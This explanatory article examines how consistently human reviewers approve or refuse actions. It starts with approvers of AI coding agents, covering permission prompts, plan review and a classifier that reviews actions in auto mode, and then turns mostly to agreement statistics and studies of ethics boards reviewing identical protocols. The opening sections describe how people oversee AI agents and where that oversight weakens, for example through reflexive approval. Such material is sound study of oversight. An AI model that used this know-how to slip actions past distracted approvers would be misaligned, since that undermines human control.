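# How consistently people approve or reject the actions of AI agents

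## What it means for reviewers to be consistent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agents first ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the action. How much protection this gives depends on how often approvers answer correctly and on whether a different approver would have given the same answer to the same request.

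Suppose a programmer has asked a coding agent to get a project's failing tests running again. The agent shows a permission prompt, a message that asks for a decision on one action. The prompt contains the description "Remove leftover files", the command `git clean -fdx`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" Ruth allows it because leftover files often break tests. She considers the project's own code safe, since the command deletes only files that git, the program that records the project's history, does not track. Peter sees the same prompt and refuses because the `x` extends the deletion to files that the programmers have told git to ignore. People often keep passwords and local settings in such files, with no other copy.

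### The approver's task

Ruth and Peter are invented, but the prompt follows the layout that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt lists up to four options below the question: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of this type; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no. A plain yes runs the command. The option to stop asking saves a rule that also covers later sessions on the same project, so one answer can approve many commands that no person will see. If the approver refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and tries another approach. A refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn.

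Which actions a person is asked to approve depends on the product and its settings. In one setting, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking. It asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

Approvers also judge finished code. An agent can submit its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before it joins the project. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes. The reviewer does not have to decide within seconds, and can read every line and run the tests. Approvers can also judge a plan before the work exists. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project, writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the approver accepts it. The approver can accept the plan and leave the edits to automatic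 checks, accept it and review each edit by hand, or ask the agent to keep planning.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably harmless. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence that users review plans more carefully, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan can mean little more than asking for a change to part of it.

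In auto mode, a classifier, which is a second AI model, reviews actions instead of the person. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so Claude Code users now see far fewer approval prompts than a year ago. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Ethics boards as a comparison

Studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents are few and recent, but ethics boards have done similar work for much longer. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It judges the study's protocol, a written plan that covers whom the researchers will recruit, what they will do, what could go wrong and what they will tell participants beforehand.

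The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which the Health Research Authority (HRA) issues jointly with the devolved administrations, sets out the British rules. Committee members are volunteers, and at least five must attend a meeting, including the chair and one lay member with no professional role in research. They weigh the study's expected benefits against its risks and burdens, and take the applicant's information on trust. They give a first answer within 30 days: favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable. A study that needs review cannot begin without a favourable opinion. The HRA encourages applicants to attend the meeting, and sends studies that raise no material ethical issue to a smaller sub-committee.

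American boards work similarly. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board has at least five members, and approval normally takes a majority of those present at a meeting. The board can approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits", a standard that two careful boards can interpret differently.

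The boards' position is fairly similar to Ruth and Peter's. In both settings, a person or group decides from a description whether a possibly harmful action should go ahead. Boards are an especially useful comparison because researchers have given many of them identical protocols, and the boards have reached different decisions. But a board has weeks to deliberate as a group, whereas an approver usually decides alone in seconds.

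Research ethics review and permission prompts don't ordinarily reveal disagreements between reviewers. A British research proposal goes to no more than one ethics committee, with narrow exceptions. Since January 2020, American institutions that take part in the same federally regulated study have mostly had to rely on a single review board. A permission prompt appears on one user's screen. When each item gets only one verdict, the records can't show whether another reviewer would have decided differently. To find out, someone has to deliberately give the same item to several reviewers.

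### Agreement and correctness

That Ruth and Peter disagree is one fact about them. Whether Peter would refuse again next week, after forty other prompts, is a separate matter, and so is whether refusing was right. Statisticians often call the match between one rater and another "reliability" and the match between a rater and a known standard "validity", as Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, point out. (How sure reviewers are, compared with how often they are right, is their calibration, which is a further question still.)

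Approvers who often agree can still be wrong. For example, two approvers who allow every request always agree, even on requests they should reject. Disagreement is more informative because it shows a minimum error rate. If the right answer to each request is either yes or no, one of the two approvers is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 100 requests, at least 20 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, so their average error rate is at least 10%. In general, the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. The same reasoning applies to one person who answers the same request differently on two days.

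The bound holds only if there is a right answer, and people can dispute whether there is one. If Ruth is answering for her own hobby project, which she could rebuild in an afternoon, and Peter for the hospital records he looks after, the difference between their answers is not a defect. It is a defect when both act for the same organisation on the same project, because what happens to the files then depends on which of them reviews the action.

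### Where disagreement comes from

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing, whether by different people or by one person at different times. It distinguishes noise from bias, the error that most judges share. If every approver in a company overlooks the `x` in `git clean -fdx`, they share a bias that comparing their decisions will not reveal.

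Sibony and Sunstein's summary of their book divides noise into three kinds, using the example of two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. Level noise is the difference in their average harshness. Pattern noise, the largest part in many settings, occurs when the judges rank the cases differently. For example, a generally stern judge can be mild about certain offences, and a lenient one can be severe when the victim was vulnerable. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who may be tired on Monday and rested on Wednesday. Total noise can be large. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

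If one approver, Peter, refuses 20 prompts in 100 and another, Ruth, refuses 5, they differ in overall strictness. They could also refuse equally often but disagree about which prompts to refuse, because Ruth worries about anything that sends data over the network and Peter worries about deletions. Peter might also allow in the evening what he refused that morning. A single round of verdicts is enough to compare strictness. To separate a lasting difference in worries from a passing mood, an investigator has to show the same person the same item twice, ideally far enough apart that the person does not remember the first answer.

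### Pairwise agreement and kappa

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two reviewers drawn at random give the same verdict on the same item. If *n* reviewers judge an item, of whom *a* allow it and *r* refuse it, then

pairwise agreement = [*a*(*a* − 1) + *r*(*r* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The numerator counts the matching pairs of answers, and the denominator counts all pairs. Suppose ten approvers see Ruth and Peter's prompt, and seven allow it. The formula gives (42 + 6) / 90, or 53%. Even with a majority of seven in ten, two of these people picked at random would disagree almost half the time. An even split gives 44%, the lowest value possible with ten people and two answers, so 53% is close to the minimum. For a set of items, the score is the average across the items.

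When reviewers have more than two answers to choose from, as ethics boards do, measured agreement depends heavily on which answers the analyst counts as the same. Suppose four of ten boards approve a protocol, five require changes and one rejects it. Pairwise agreement is 36% if the analyst treats the three verdicts as different, 47% if "changes required" counts as a refusal, and 80% if it counts as an approval.

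Some agreement is luck. Two approvers who each toss a coin for every prompt will match half the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, removes the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which the two people agreed, and "expected" is the share on which they would have agreed had each handed out the same number of approvals at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance; the value can fall below zero. Here is an invented set of 100 prompts, chosen to be difficult:

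| | Peter allows | Peter refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth allows** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Ruth refuses** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ruth and Peter both allow 45 of the 100 prompts and both refuse 35, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Ruth allows 60% of the prompts and Peter allows 50%. By chance, they would both allow 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the prompts and both refuse 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

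The table also shows roughly where the noise comes from. Ruth and Peter disagree on twenty prompts. Ruth allows ten more prompts than Peter, so their difference in strictness accounts for at least ten of those disagreements. The other ten, five in each direction, must come from differences over particular prompts or from when each of them answered.

With more than two reviewers, analysts often use Fleiss's kappa, which compares average pairwise agreement with the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the overall share of approvals. It needs several items. If many reviewers judge a single item, both figures come from the same split, so kappa is zero or slightly below whether the vote was 5 to 5 or 9 to 1. Pairwise agreement is still informative in experiments with only one protocol or command.

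### When approvers allow almost everything

The first table had many refusals. Ordinary permission prompts look more like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Peter allows | Peter refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth allows** | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| **Ruth refuses** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 97 | 3 | 100 |

Observed agreement has risen to 0.96, but two people who each allow 97% of prompts at random would agree on 94.2% of them (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.942). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31, roughly half its earlier value.

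If Ruth and Peter each refuse three prompts, kappa varies much more than raw agreement with how many of those refusals they share. If they share all three, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. If they share two, agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.66. If they share none, agreement is still 94%, but kappa is −0.03. Raw agreement stays high because there are so few refusals, while kappa depends almost entirely on whether those refusals overlap. This also makes kappa fragile, since one prompt can change it by about 0.34.

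Statisticians have known of this effect, the kappa paradox, since at least 1990. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. Agreement on whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88 for the same data. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which also stays near the raw agreement when one answer is much more common.

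That advice is doubtful for approvers. AC1 is 0.94 in the case where Ruth and Peter never refuse the same prompt. This is a reasonable description of how often their verdicts match, but a poor guide to whether they recognise the same dangers, and recognising dangers is the reason for having approvers. A better option is to report agreement on each verdict separately, an older proposal by Cicchetti and Feinstein, two of the statisticians who described the paradox. In the table above, the two approvers give 194 approvals between them, and the other person also approves in 190 of these cases (98%). They give six refusals, and the other person also refuses in two (33%).

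### Catch rate and false refusal rate

None of these figures measures who was right. That requires someone to determine the correct verdict on each item independently of the approvers. The catch rate is then the share of unacceptable actions that approvers refuse, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable actions that they refuse. In medical statistics, the catch rate is called sensitivity, and the false refusal rate is one minus specificity.

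Say Peter sees 200 prompts and should refuse 20 of them. He refuses 12 of those 20, a catch rate of 60%, and 9 of the 180 acceptable ones, a false refusal rate of 5%. He is right on 183 of the 200 prompts, or 91.5%. A colleague who allows everything is right on 180, or 90%, which is almost as high even though the colleague stops none of the 12 bad actions that Peter stopped. The catch rate also has to be read alongside the false refusal rate, because anyone can catch 100% of bad actions by refusing everything. An approver who becomes stricter without getting better at telling good requests from bad will raise both rates.

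It can be hard to decide which verdict is correct. Whether `git clean -fdx` did harm depends on what was in the folder, and the prompt did not list the contents. If the ignored files it deleted turned out to be worthless, Ruth was right judging by the outcome, but she may still have been wrong to allow the command without checking, given what she could see. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the investigator says which standard applies.

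The two rates also explain why kappas from different studies are hard to compare. If Ruth and Peter both have a catch rate of 60% and a false refusal rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent, their agreement and kappa still depend on how many prompts deserve refusal. When half of them do, Ruth and Peter agree 71% of the time and kappa is 0.34. When one in ten does, they agree 87% of the time and kappa is 0.29. When one in a hundred does, they agree 90% of the time and kappa is 0.06. A reader who saw only the agreement figures would think the approvers had improved, and a reader who saw only the kappas would think they had got much worse, although only the share of dangerous prompts changed.

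## One trial protocol before twelve UK ethics boards

In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to twelve UK ethics boards, whose members did not know that other boards had received it. Nine boards approved the trial. The other three refused it because of how the researchers proposed to obtain parents' consent.

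### The feeding trial

Premature babies need milk every few hours, and many also need blood transfusions. Some doctors stop feeds for about 12 hours around a transfusion because they fear feeding can trigger necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that affects about one in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. Other doctors think stopping the feeds is more dangerous. The WHEAT trial would compare the two practices by randomly assigning about 4,500 babies to one or the other. Both were already common in British hospitals, so no baby would receive an experimental treatment.

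Gale and colleagues intended to run the trial. They gave it four features that make large trials cheaper and easier to recruit for, but that a board might dislike. They would take all their data from existing electronic patient records. The information sheet for parents would be only two pages long. It would suggest that babies might be safer in the trial, since care outside it followed the local team's preference and "may involve more risk". Finally, consent would be opt-out. Staff would explain the trial to the parents, usually within a day of the baby's admission, and enrol the baby unless the parents said no.

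The researchers defended the opt-out at some length in their application. They argued that trials that ask people to opt in tend to recruit a healthier group, so the results apply less well to everyone else. They also thought that parents might decline the trial because of the burden of deciding and an exaggerated idea of the risk. In ordinary care, hospitals did not ask parents to consent to either feeding practice.

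### How the boards came to review it

The HRA asked 88 boards whether they would take part in a test of consistency. Twenty-seven agreed, and the other 61 gave no reason for declining. The HRA then chose volunteers that did not share an administrator, since a shared administrator might have noticed the duplicates. The researchers could attend the meetings of twelve of these boards, and they included all twelve. Coordinators at four boards noticed the duplication anyway, and the HRA told them about the test in confidence so that the members would not find out.

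The members therefore treated the application as a real one, which is the study's main strength. The sample is weaker because fewer than a third of the boards volunteered, and those that did may be more open to scrutiny than the rest or more confident in their own judgement. Their chairs also knew that a test was coming, though they didn't know which application it would be.

Gale and colleagues standardised their written replies so that every board based its decision on the same information. They accepted most of the changes boards requested, such as adding details of a hospital's patient advice service, but they defended the four features and would not remove them. Everyone running the study had agreed beforehand that the boards' verdicts would not count as permission to start the trial.

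### Nine approvals and three refusals

Nine of the twelve boards approved the trial and three refused it. Twelve boards make 66 pairs. The approvals account for 36 matching pairs and the refusals for 3, so 39 of the 66 pairs agree, or 59%. The lowest possible figure for twelve boards is 45%, from an even split. Two of these boards drawn at random would disagree about four times in ten. If the trial had a right answer, either three or nine boards got it wrong.

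The 59% pairwise agreement is a rough estimate. Nine of the twelve boards approved, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such boards that would approve is 43% to 95%. Pairwise agreement could therefore be anywhere from 50% to about 90%. These ranges don't account for the boards having volunteered.

Kappa isn't useful for a single protocol, because with twelve boards it is −0.09 whether they split nine to three, six to six or eleven to one. A meaningful kappa requires the same boards to judge several protocols. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared the decisions of three boards in one health region on the same 18 applications. All three boards reached the same decision on 11 of them. Two of the three may still have agreed on each of the other seven, so pairwise agreement was between 61% and 74%, not far from the WHEAT figure. Kappa was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval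 from −0.06 to 0.73, which is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

### The same objections and different verdicts

The twelve WHEAT boards agreed more after their first meetings than in their final decisions. At first, one refused outright, and the other eleven asked for a written response before deciding. If that request counts as a verdict, 55 of the 66 pairs of boards agreed, or 83%. Agreement fell to 59% once the researchers had replied and the boards had to choose, because some boards that had made the same request reached opposite decisions.

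The boards' objections were also similar. No board objected to the use of patient records. Ten objected to the statement about the benefits of taking part, some because they found it coercive. Eight questioned opt-out consent, according to the paper's board-by-board table, though the figure in its abstract is nine. Six boards raised both points, but three of them approved the trial and three refused it, so knowing that a board had raised both would not have helped predict its verdict.

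The researchers handled the two objections differently. On the benefits they compromised, replacing the disputed sentence with a milder one, that taking part "may confer non-specific benefits". Every board that had complained and was still in correspondence accepted this. On consent, they offered explanations and extra paperwork but would not switch to opt-in. The boards' positions on that point then decided the outcome:

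| Response to opt-out consent | Boards | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | 4 | All approved |
| Wanted a record of the parents' decision, or a form for parents to keep | 3 | All approved |
| Asked for more justification | 1 | Approved |
| Objected to opt-out consent itself | 4 | 1 approved, 3 refused |

Four boards objected to opt-out consent itself. One first wrote that it did not seem ethical, because it always gives parents a subtle push towards taking part, but changed its mind when the researchers sent more data supporting the method. The other three refused. One accepted that opt-out consent is sometimes justified, but not here, partly because parents would take it as a sign that the trial carried no risk. Another held that since staff had an opportunity to ask parents, they should ask. The third wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept that the Committee recognises"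 and called it recruitment without consent. The last two objections would rule out opt-out consent in most trials, not just WHEAT.

Conversation with the researchers does not explain the split either. They had spoken to all three boards that refused, in person or by telephone, but never to two of the boards that approved. Boards that disliked the same document sometimes wanted different changes. One wanted the information sheet rewritten to cover everything in the national guidance, and another found its two pages too long and complex.

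Two of the three refusing boards had asked for an opt-in consent form. In an ordinary application, researchers who mainly wanted to start their trial would probably have supplied one. The 59% therefore measures agreement on a contentious point where the researchers did not make the usual compromise. Boards may well agree more often on everyday applications, though some of that agreement would come from researchers doing what their board asked.

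### Boards with paediatric expertise

The HRA flagged six of the twelve boards as having specific expertise in research on children. Five of those six approved the trial and one refused it. Of the other six, four approved it and two refused.

This difference is no evidence that expertise affected the decisions, because three refusals cannot divide more evenly between two groups of six than two to one. Even if all three had fallen in the same group, the evidence would have been weak, since that would happen 18% of the time if expertise made no difference.

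The objections differ a little more. Three of the flagged boards and five of the others raised opt-out consent, though two of the flagged boards only asked for better records. Boards that often see research on newborns may be more used to the method. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time, so a study would need many more boards to test that explanation.

### Agreement in reasons

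Two boards can reach the same verdict after raising different concerns. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, tried to measure how consistently boards raise the same points. Most of their material came from the HRA's Shared Ethical Debate exercises, in which around twenty English boards review one real application that has already been through ethics review. Each board discusses it at a normal meeting and sends in its minutes. The members know it is an exercise, and they cannot question the researchers.

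Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises. In the nineteenth exercise, fifteen boards considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. In the twentieth, twenty boards considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents. Trace and Kolstoe then used the same method to analyse the WHEAT minutes, which Gale and colleagues had published.

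The researchers sorted every comment in the minutes into themes. The herbal medicine exercise produced 315 comments on 130 themes, and the sleep box exercise 530 comments on 87 themes. A theme counted as a top theme if about half the boards or more raised it. A board's consistency score is the share of its themes that were top themes. For example, one board raised 20 themes in the herbal medicine exercise, six of them top themes, and scored 0.30.

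| Exercise | Boards | Verdicts | Pairwise agreement | Top themes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 8 | 0.23 |
| Sleep box | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 14 | 0.35 |
| WHEAT | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 7 | 0.32 |

The verdicts in the first two rows are not final. A board that gives a provisional opinion is asking the researchers for changes or information, and in these exercises nobody could reply. WHEAT shows that boards can start with the same verdict and then split after the researchers reply. Trace and Kolstoe warn that the final verdicts would probably have been different if the boards had talked to the researchers. They also could not tell from the herbal medicine minutes why some boards refused when others with similar concerns gave a provisional opinion.

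Only one board in the three exercises scored above 0.5. Trace and Kolstoe conclude that boards spend much of their time, typically about 45 minutes per study, on matters that similar boards do not consider a problem.

### Whether the score measures agreement

A board's score depends heavily on how much its minutes contain. In the herbal medicine exercise, the highest-scoring board raised nine themes, including four top themes, and scored 0.44. The two lowest-scoring boards each raised 35 themes, including five top themes, and scored 0.14, even though they had raised more of the common concerns. There were only eight top themes, so a board that raised 35 themes could not have scored more than 0.23. Trace and Kolstoe argue that dividing by the total corrects for the number of themes, but it lowers the scores of boards with long minutes.

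By the same counts, the average board raised 63% of the top themes for herbal medicine, 62% for the sleep box and 67% for WHEAT. This share is not a good measure of agreement either, because a theme counts as a top theme only if at least half the boards raised it, so the share can never fall below 50%. But it suggests that the herbal medicine boards scored so much lower because they recorded more concerns of their own, not because they missed more of the shared ones.

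The cut-off matters too. Trace and Kolstoe define a top theme as one that more than half the boards raised, yet their lists include themes at exactly half: four of the 14 for the sleep box and one of the seven for WHEAT. Without these, the average scores would drop to roughly 0.27 and 0.29, assuming the loss falls evenly across boards. That is close to the 0.23 for herbal medicine, and the statistically significant gap that they report between herbal medicine and the other two exercises might disappear. (There is also a small slip in the figures, which credit one WHEAT board with eight top themes when the list has seven.)

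A more basic problem is that Trace and Kolstoe did not separate favourable comments from critical ones. In the sleep box exercise, some boards saw including vulnerable young mothers as a problem and others saw it as necessary to the research, but both kinds of comment count towards the same theme. All twelve WHEAT boards mentioned opt-out consent in their minutes, so by this measure they agreed on it perfectly, even though it was the one issue that divided their verdicts. The measure also gives a board a lower score if that board alone records a real danger.

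The raw counts are more trustworthy than the score, and they show that boards raise very different points about the same study. Of the 130 themes in the herbal medicine exercise, 106 came up at no more than a third of the boards. Most of the less common themes were administrative, and many concerned the wording of the information sheet or consent form.

### Later exercises

The HRA has run more than twenty Shared Ethical Debates, and boards' decisions may have become more consistent over the years. Trace and Kolstoe's *Reviewing code consistency is important* reports this trend but gives no figures for it, and adds that the reasons in boards' minutes still vary widely. Part of the trend could come from boards giving provisional opinions more often, which would raise agreement without bringing the boards closer on the underlying question. The paper also reports that boards used official guidance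 haphazardly. The HRA's reports on five exercises in a row noted that no board had explicitly referred to its guidance, although guidance on the topic existed each time.

In *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity*, Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025) applied the method in Australia. They invited 188 boards, of which 34 agreed and 18 sent back records of their discussions. In the mock application, researchers asked for data from an earlier trial on very premature babies to study the parents' quality of life. In one version, the parents had given broad consent to future research. In the other, the original consent form did not mention future research, and the researchers asked the board to waive the need for consent.

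Of the six boards that returned verdicts on the version with broad consent, two approved it, two asked for changes and two rejected it. Pairwise agreement was 20%, the lowest possible with six boards and three verdicts. Twelve boards judged the other version. Ten asked for changes and two rejected it, so pairwise agreement was 70%. Little can be concluded from the difference, because 11 of the 17 boards that received the first version dropped out. The higher figure again comes from boards that had asked for changes and not yet reached a final decision.

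Warren and colleagues reused the consistency score but also recorded whether each comment was favourable, which Trace and Kolstoe had not done. Their results show that boards can raise the same theme but take opposite views of it. When reviewers commented on whether the data were truly anonymous once the researchers had removed names and addresses, they accepted the claim in 35% of comments and disputed it in 35%. One reviewer saw no way for researchers to go back to the parents for consent, while another thought it feasible to contact them all.

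The board with the lowest score, 0.17, was highly confident that other boards would reach the same decision, and in ordinary work it would have had little chance to discover its mistake. Warren and colleagues also suspected that some boards had treated the exercise as a test of how many problems they could find. That suspicion is a reason to give more weight to WHEAT, whose reviewers thought they were deciding a real case.

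### Whether boards should agree

Some ethicists do not regard this variation as a failure. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan, 2019) describes a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. Following an algorithm makes the decisions consistent but excludes many morally relevant factors, while using discretion lets those factors in but makes the decisions vary. Friesen and colleagues compare ethics boards with criminal courts, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein might, but they favour discretion, with safeguards to limit the inconsistency.

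For WHEAT, a rule that opt-out consent is never valid in a trial would have produced twelve refusals, and a rule that it is always valid for treatments already in common use would have produced twelve approvals. Either algorithm would have made the boards perfectly consistent, but it would have kept them from considering how ill these babies were or what their parents were likely to understand in the first day after admission.

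McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, also denies that inconsistent outcomes are a sign of failure, and stresses fair procedure instead. By that standard most of the WHEAT boards did well, since they gave their reasons and considered the researchers' replies before deciding. The board that refused without asking for a written reply is harder to defend, because another board with a similar first reaction changed its mind after seeing more evidence.

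Warren, quoted in the Australian Research Data Commons article *Same Data, Different Decisions*, wants room for local decisions and cultural differences, provided that all boards work within the same ethical and legal framework. Local circumstances may be a good reason for variation when a board judges research in its own hospital or community, but they do little to justify it for WHEAT, which was to run in hospitals all over the UK. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document*, any board in the national service can generally review any study, so the board that decides may have no connection with the places where the research will happen.

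The reply to all of these arguments is that a researcher's result should not depend on which board receives the application. McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025), in *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, grant that boards may reasonably disagree but hold that some predictability is important, especially when a board makes a decision under statute, such as waiving consent. Eckstein says in the ARDC article that if boards reach different conclusions about the same application, researchers and the public may feel that the system does not mean very much.

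The case for discretion supports letting a board respond to morally relevant features of a study. It does not really justify the differences between the twelve WHEAT boards, because they all reviewed the same study. Friesen and colleagues can fairly say that some variation of this kind is acceptable if it lets boards use their judgement, but it is still a drawback, and their interest in safeguards suggests that they would like less of it.

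How much of this inconsistency boards could avoid depends on what they disagree about. The board that was persuaded by more data had apparently been mistaken, or at least uninformed, about how opt-out consent works in practice. Better guidance could prevent disagreements like that, and Gale and colleagues called for guidance on this point. They also thought the three refusing boards had given too little weight to the parents who helped design the trial, though they were not neutral, since the application was their own. If a board understands the evidence and still thinks that parents of a very sick baby should have to give explicit consent, rather than have their baby enrolled unless they object, it has made no factual error that training could correct.

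Variation also weakens the protection boards are meant to provide. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think a refusal is unjustified to apply to another board, which HRA guidance allows. Three of the twelve WHEAT boards refused the trial, so an applicant assigned to one at random would have had a 25% chance of refusal. If a refused applicant could then be assigned at random to one of the other eleven, and that board decided as it did in the study, the chance of two refusals would be 3/12 × 2/11, or less than 5%. A researcher willing to apply twice would therefore almost always get the trial approved, even if the boards that refused it were right.

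## Flawed and re-reviewed protocols before American committees

The WHEAT trial had no agreed right answer, so we can't be certain whether the nine boards that approved it or the three that refused it were mistaken. In an older American experiment, reported in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols, all with known faults, to 32 boards at major universities with medical schools. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. Twenty-two boards judged all three protocols and recorded their reasons.

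### Similar verdicts for different reasons

Given these faults, a board should have rejected every protocol or demanded changes. Goldman and Katz reported that the boards were fairly consistent in not approving the protocols, but very inconsistent in their reasons for the same decision. For example, the boards generally objected to the consent forms but did not identify the same omissions.

*Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a set of summaries published in 2003 by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives a harsher account. It reports that a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Both accounts can be true if some boards did not object to the design but held up the protocol over the consent form. In that case, the boards often reached the right verdict but missed one of the main reasons for it.

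Agreement between boards on a protocol with many faults is therefore weak evidence that they would catch any particular one. Suppose a protocol has three faults, each board has an even chance of noticing each one, and a board withholds approval if it notices any. Seven boards in eight would withhold approval, and two random boards would give the same verdict 78% of the time. But about a quarter of the pairs that both withheld approval would have no objection in common. If the researchers then repaired two of the faults, half the boards would approve the protocol despite the remaining fault.

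Something similar can happen in ordinary review, where a board lists the problems it has found and the researchers fix those. In the invented example, the average board would find half the faults, and the other half would remain when the researchers resubmitted the protocol.

Goldman and Katz's design measures something close to a catch rate, which WHEAT could not do. It cannot measure a false refusal rate, because all three protocols were flawed. The boards also knew they were in a study and may have looked harder for problems than usual.

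Ordinary boards don't often withhold approval. The National Academies describe a 1984 study by Chlebowski of one board at a large teaching hospital, which received 168 new protocols in a year. The board approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, deferred the other 8%, and rejected none. Researchers revised nine of the 13 deferred protocols and got them approved, and they dropped the other four.

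### Whether boards should judge the design

The chair of one of the 22 boards disputed the standard Goldman and Katz had applied. The chair thought that judging scientific design was not part of a board's job, and that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent. If the chair was right about design, bad design alone was not a reason for a board to reject a study. The boards should still have refused the protocols or required changes because of their ethical problems and consent forms.

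The federal rules support Goldman and Katz by requiring boards to make sure that researchers minimise risk by using procedures "consistent with sound research design". Reviewing the design also matters ethically, because a study that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. The board in Chlebowski's study reasoned similarly when it deferred some protocols because the design seemed unlikely to answer the research question, which made it hard to compare the risks with the benefits.

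The dispute over whether boards should judge technical quality has lasted, though. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), writing as members of an American Psychological Association committee on research standards, could not agree on it in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*. They thought medical school boards were more likely than liberal arts college boards to criticise the science, because clinical trials usually carry more risk. They also worried that boards would apply rules developed for drug trials to psychology experiments.

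If boards disagree about what they are supposed to judge, some of their inconsistency comes from that disagreement rather than from differences in care or skill. Two boards could notice the same weak design and differ only on whether to mention it. An organisation could remove that kind of inconsistency by deciding what all its reviewers should judge, which is much easier than making them more perceptive.

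### Animal research protocols judged twice

American universities have separate committees for research on animals. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) tested 50 of these committees with 150 real protocols, three for each committee. After one committee had judged a protocol in the normal way, a different committee judged it again.

The two sets of verdicts were statistically unrelated, which corresponds to a kappa of about zero. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

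The committees may still have agreed about most protocols. If two committees each approve 90% of protocols at random, they agree on 82% of them, and a protocol that one refuses has a 90% chance of being approved by the other. If they each approve 60% at random, they agree on 52%. In both cases the refusals are arbitrary, because the second committee is no more likely to refuse a protocol that the first refused than any other protocol.

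This result is fairly informative because the sample included 150 protocols. If there are two possible verdicts and the true kappa is zero, the kappa measured from a sample of that size will fall within 0.16 of zero about 95% of the time. A true kappa of 0.5 would almost certainly have produced a detectable relation, unless refusals were very rare. With only 18 applications, Angell and colleagues could rule out neither zero nor 0.5.

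A difference in strictness can't explain the result either. If the second committee had only been stricter, it would have refused the protocols that the first one refused and some others. The committees would have agreed less often, but their verdicts would still have been related. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's terms, the disagreement must have been mostly pattern noise or occasion noise.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the committees knowing different things. A university's own committee may know the laboratory and be able to ask the researchers what they meant, whereas an outside committee has to rely more on the written protocol. Plous and Herzog found that reviewers considered 61% of the protocols hard to understand, badly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. When a protocol is unclear, each reviewer has to guess what the researchers intend,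 and different guesses can lead to different verdicts.

Plous and Herzog also compared individual reviewers' ratings, in case the committees' procedures had caused the disagreement. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that the reviewers disagreed significantly on every aspect except how much pain the animals were likely to suffer, the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria.

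An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In 1989, Dresser had 32 American committees review four hypothetical protocols for common animal experiments. Varga reports that the committees generally agreed that the researchers should refine the experiments to reduce pain and distress. They agreed less on how to assess whether using animals was justified.

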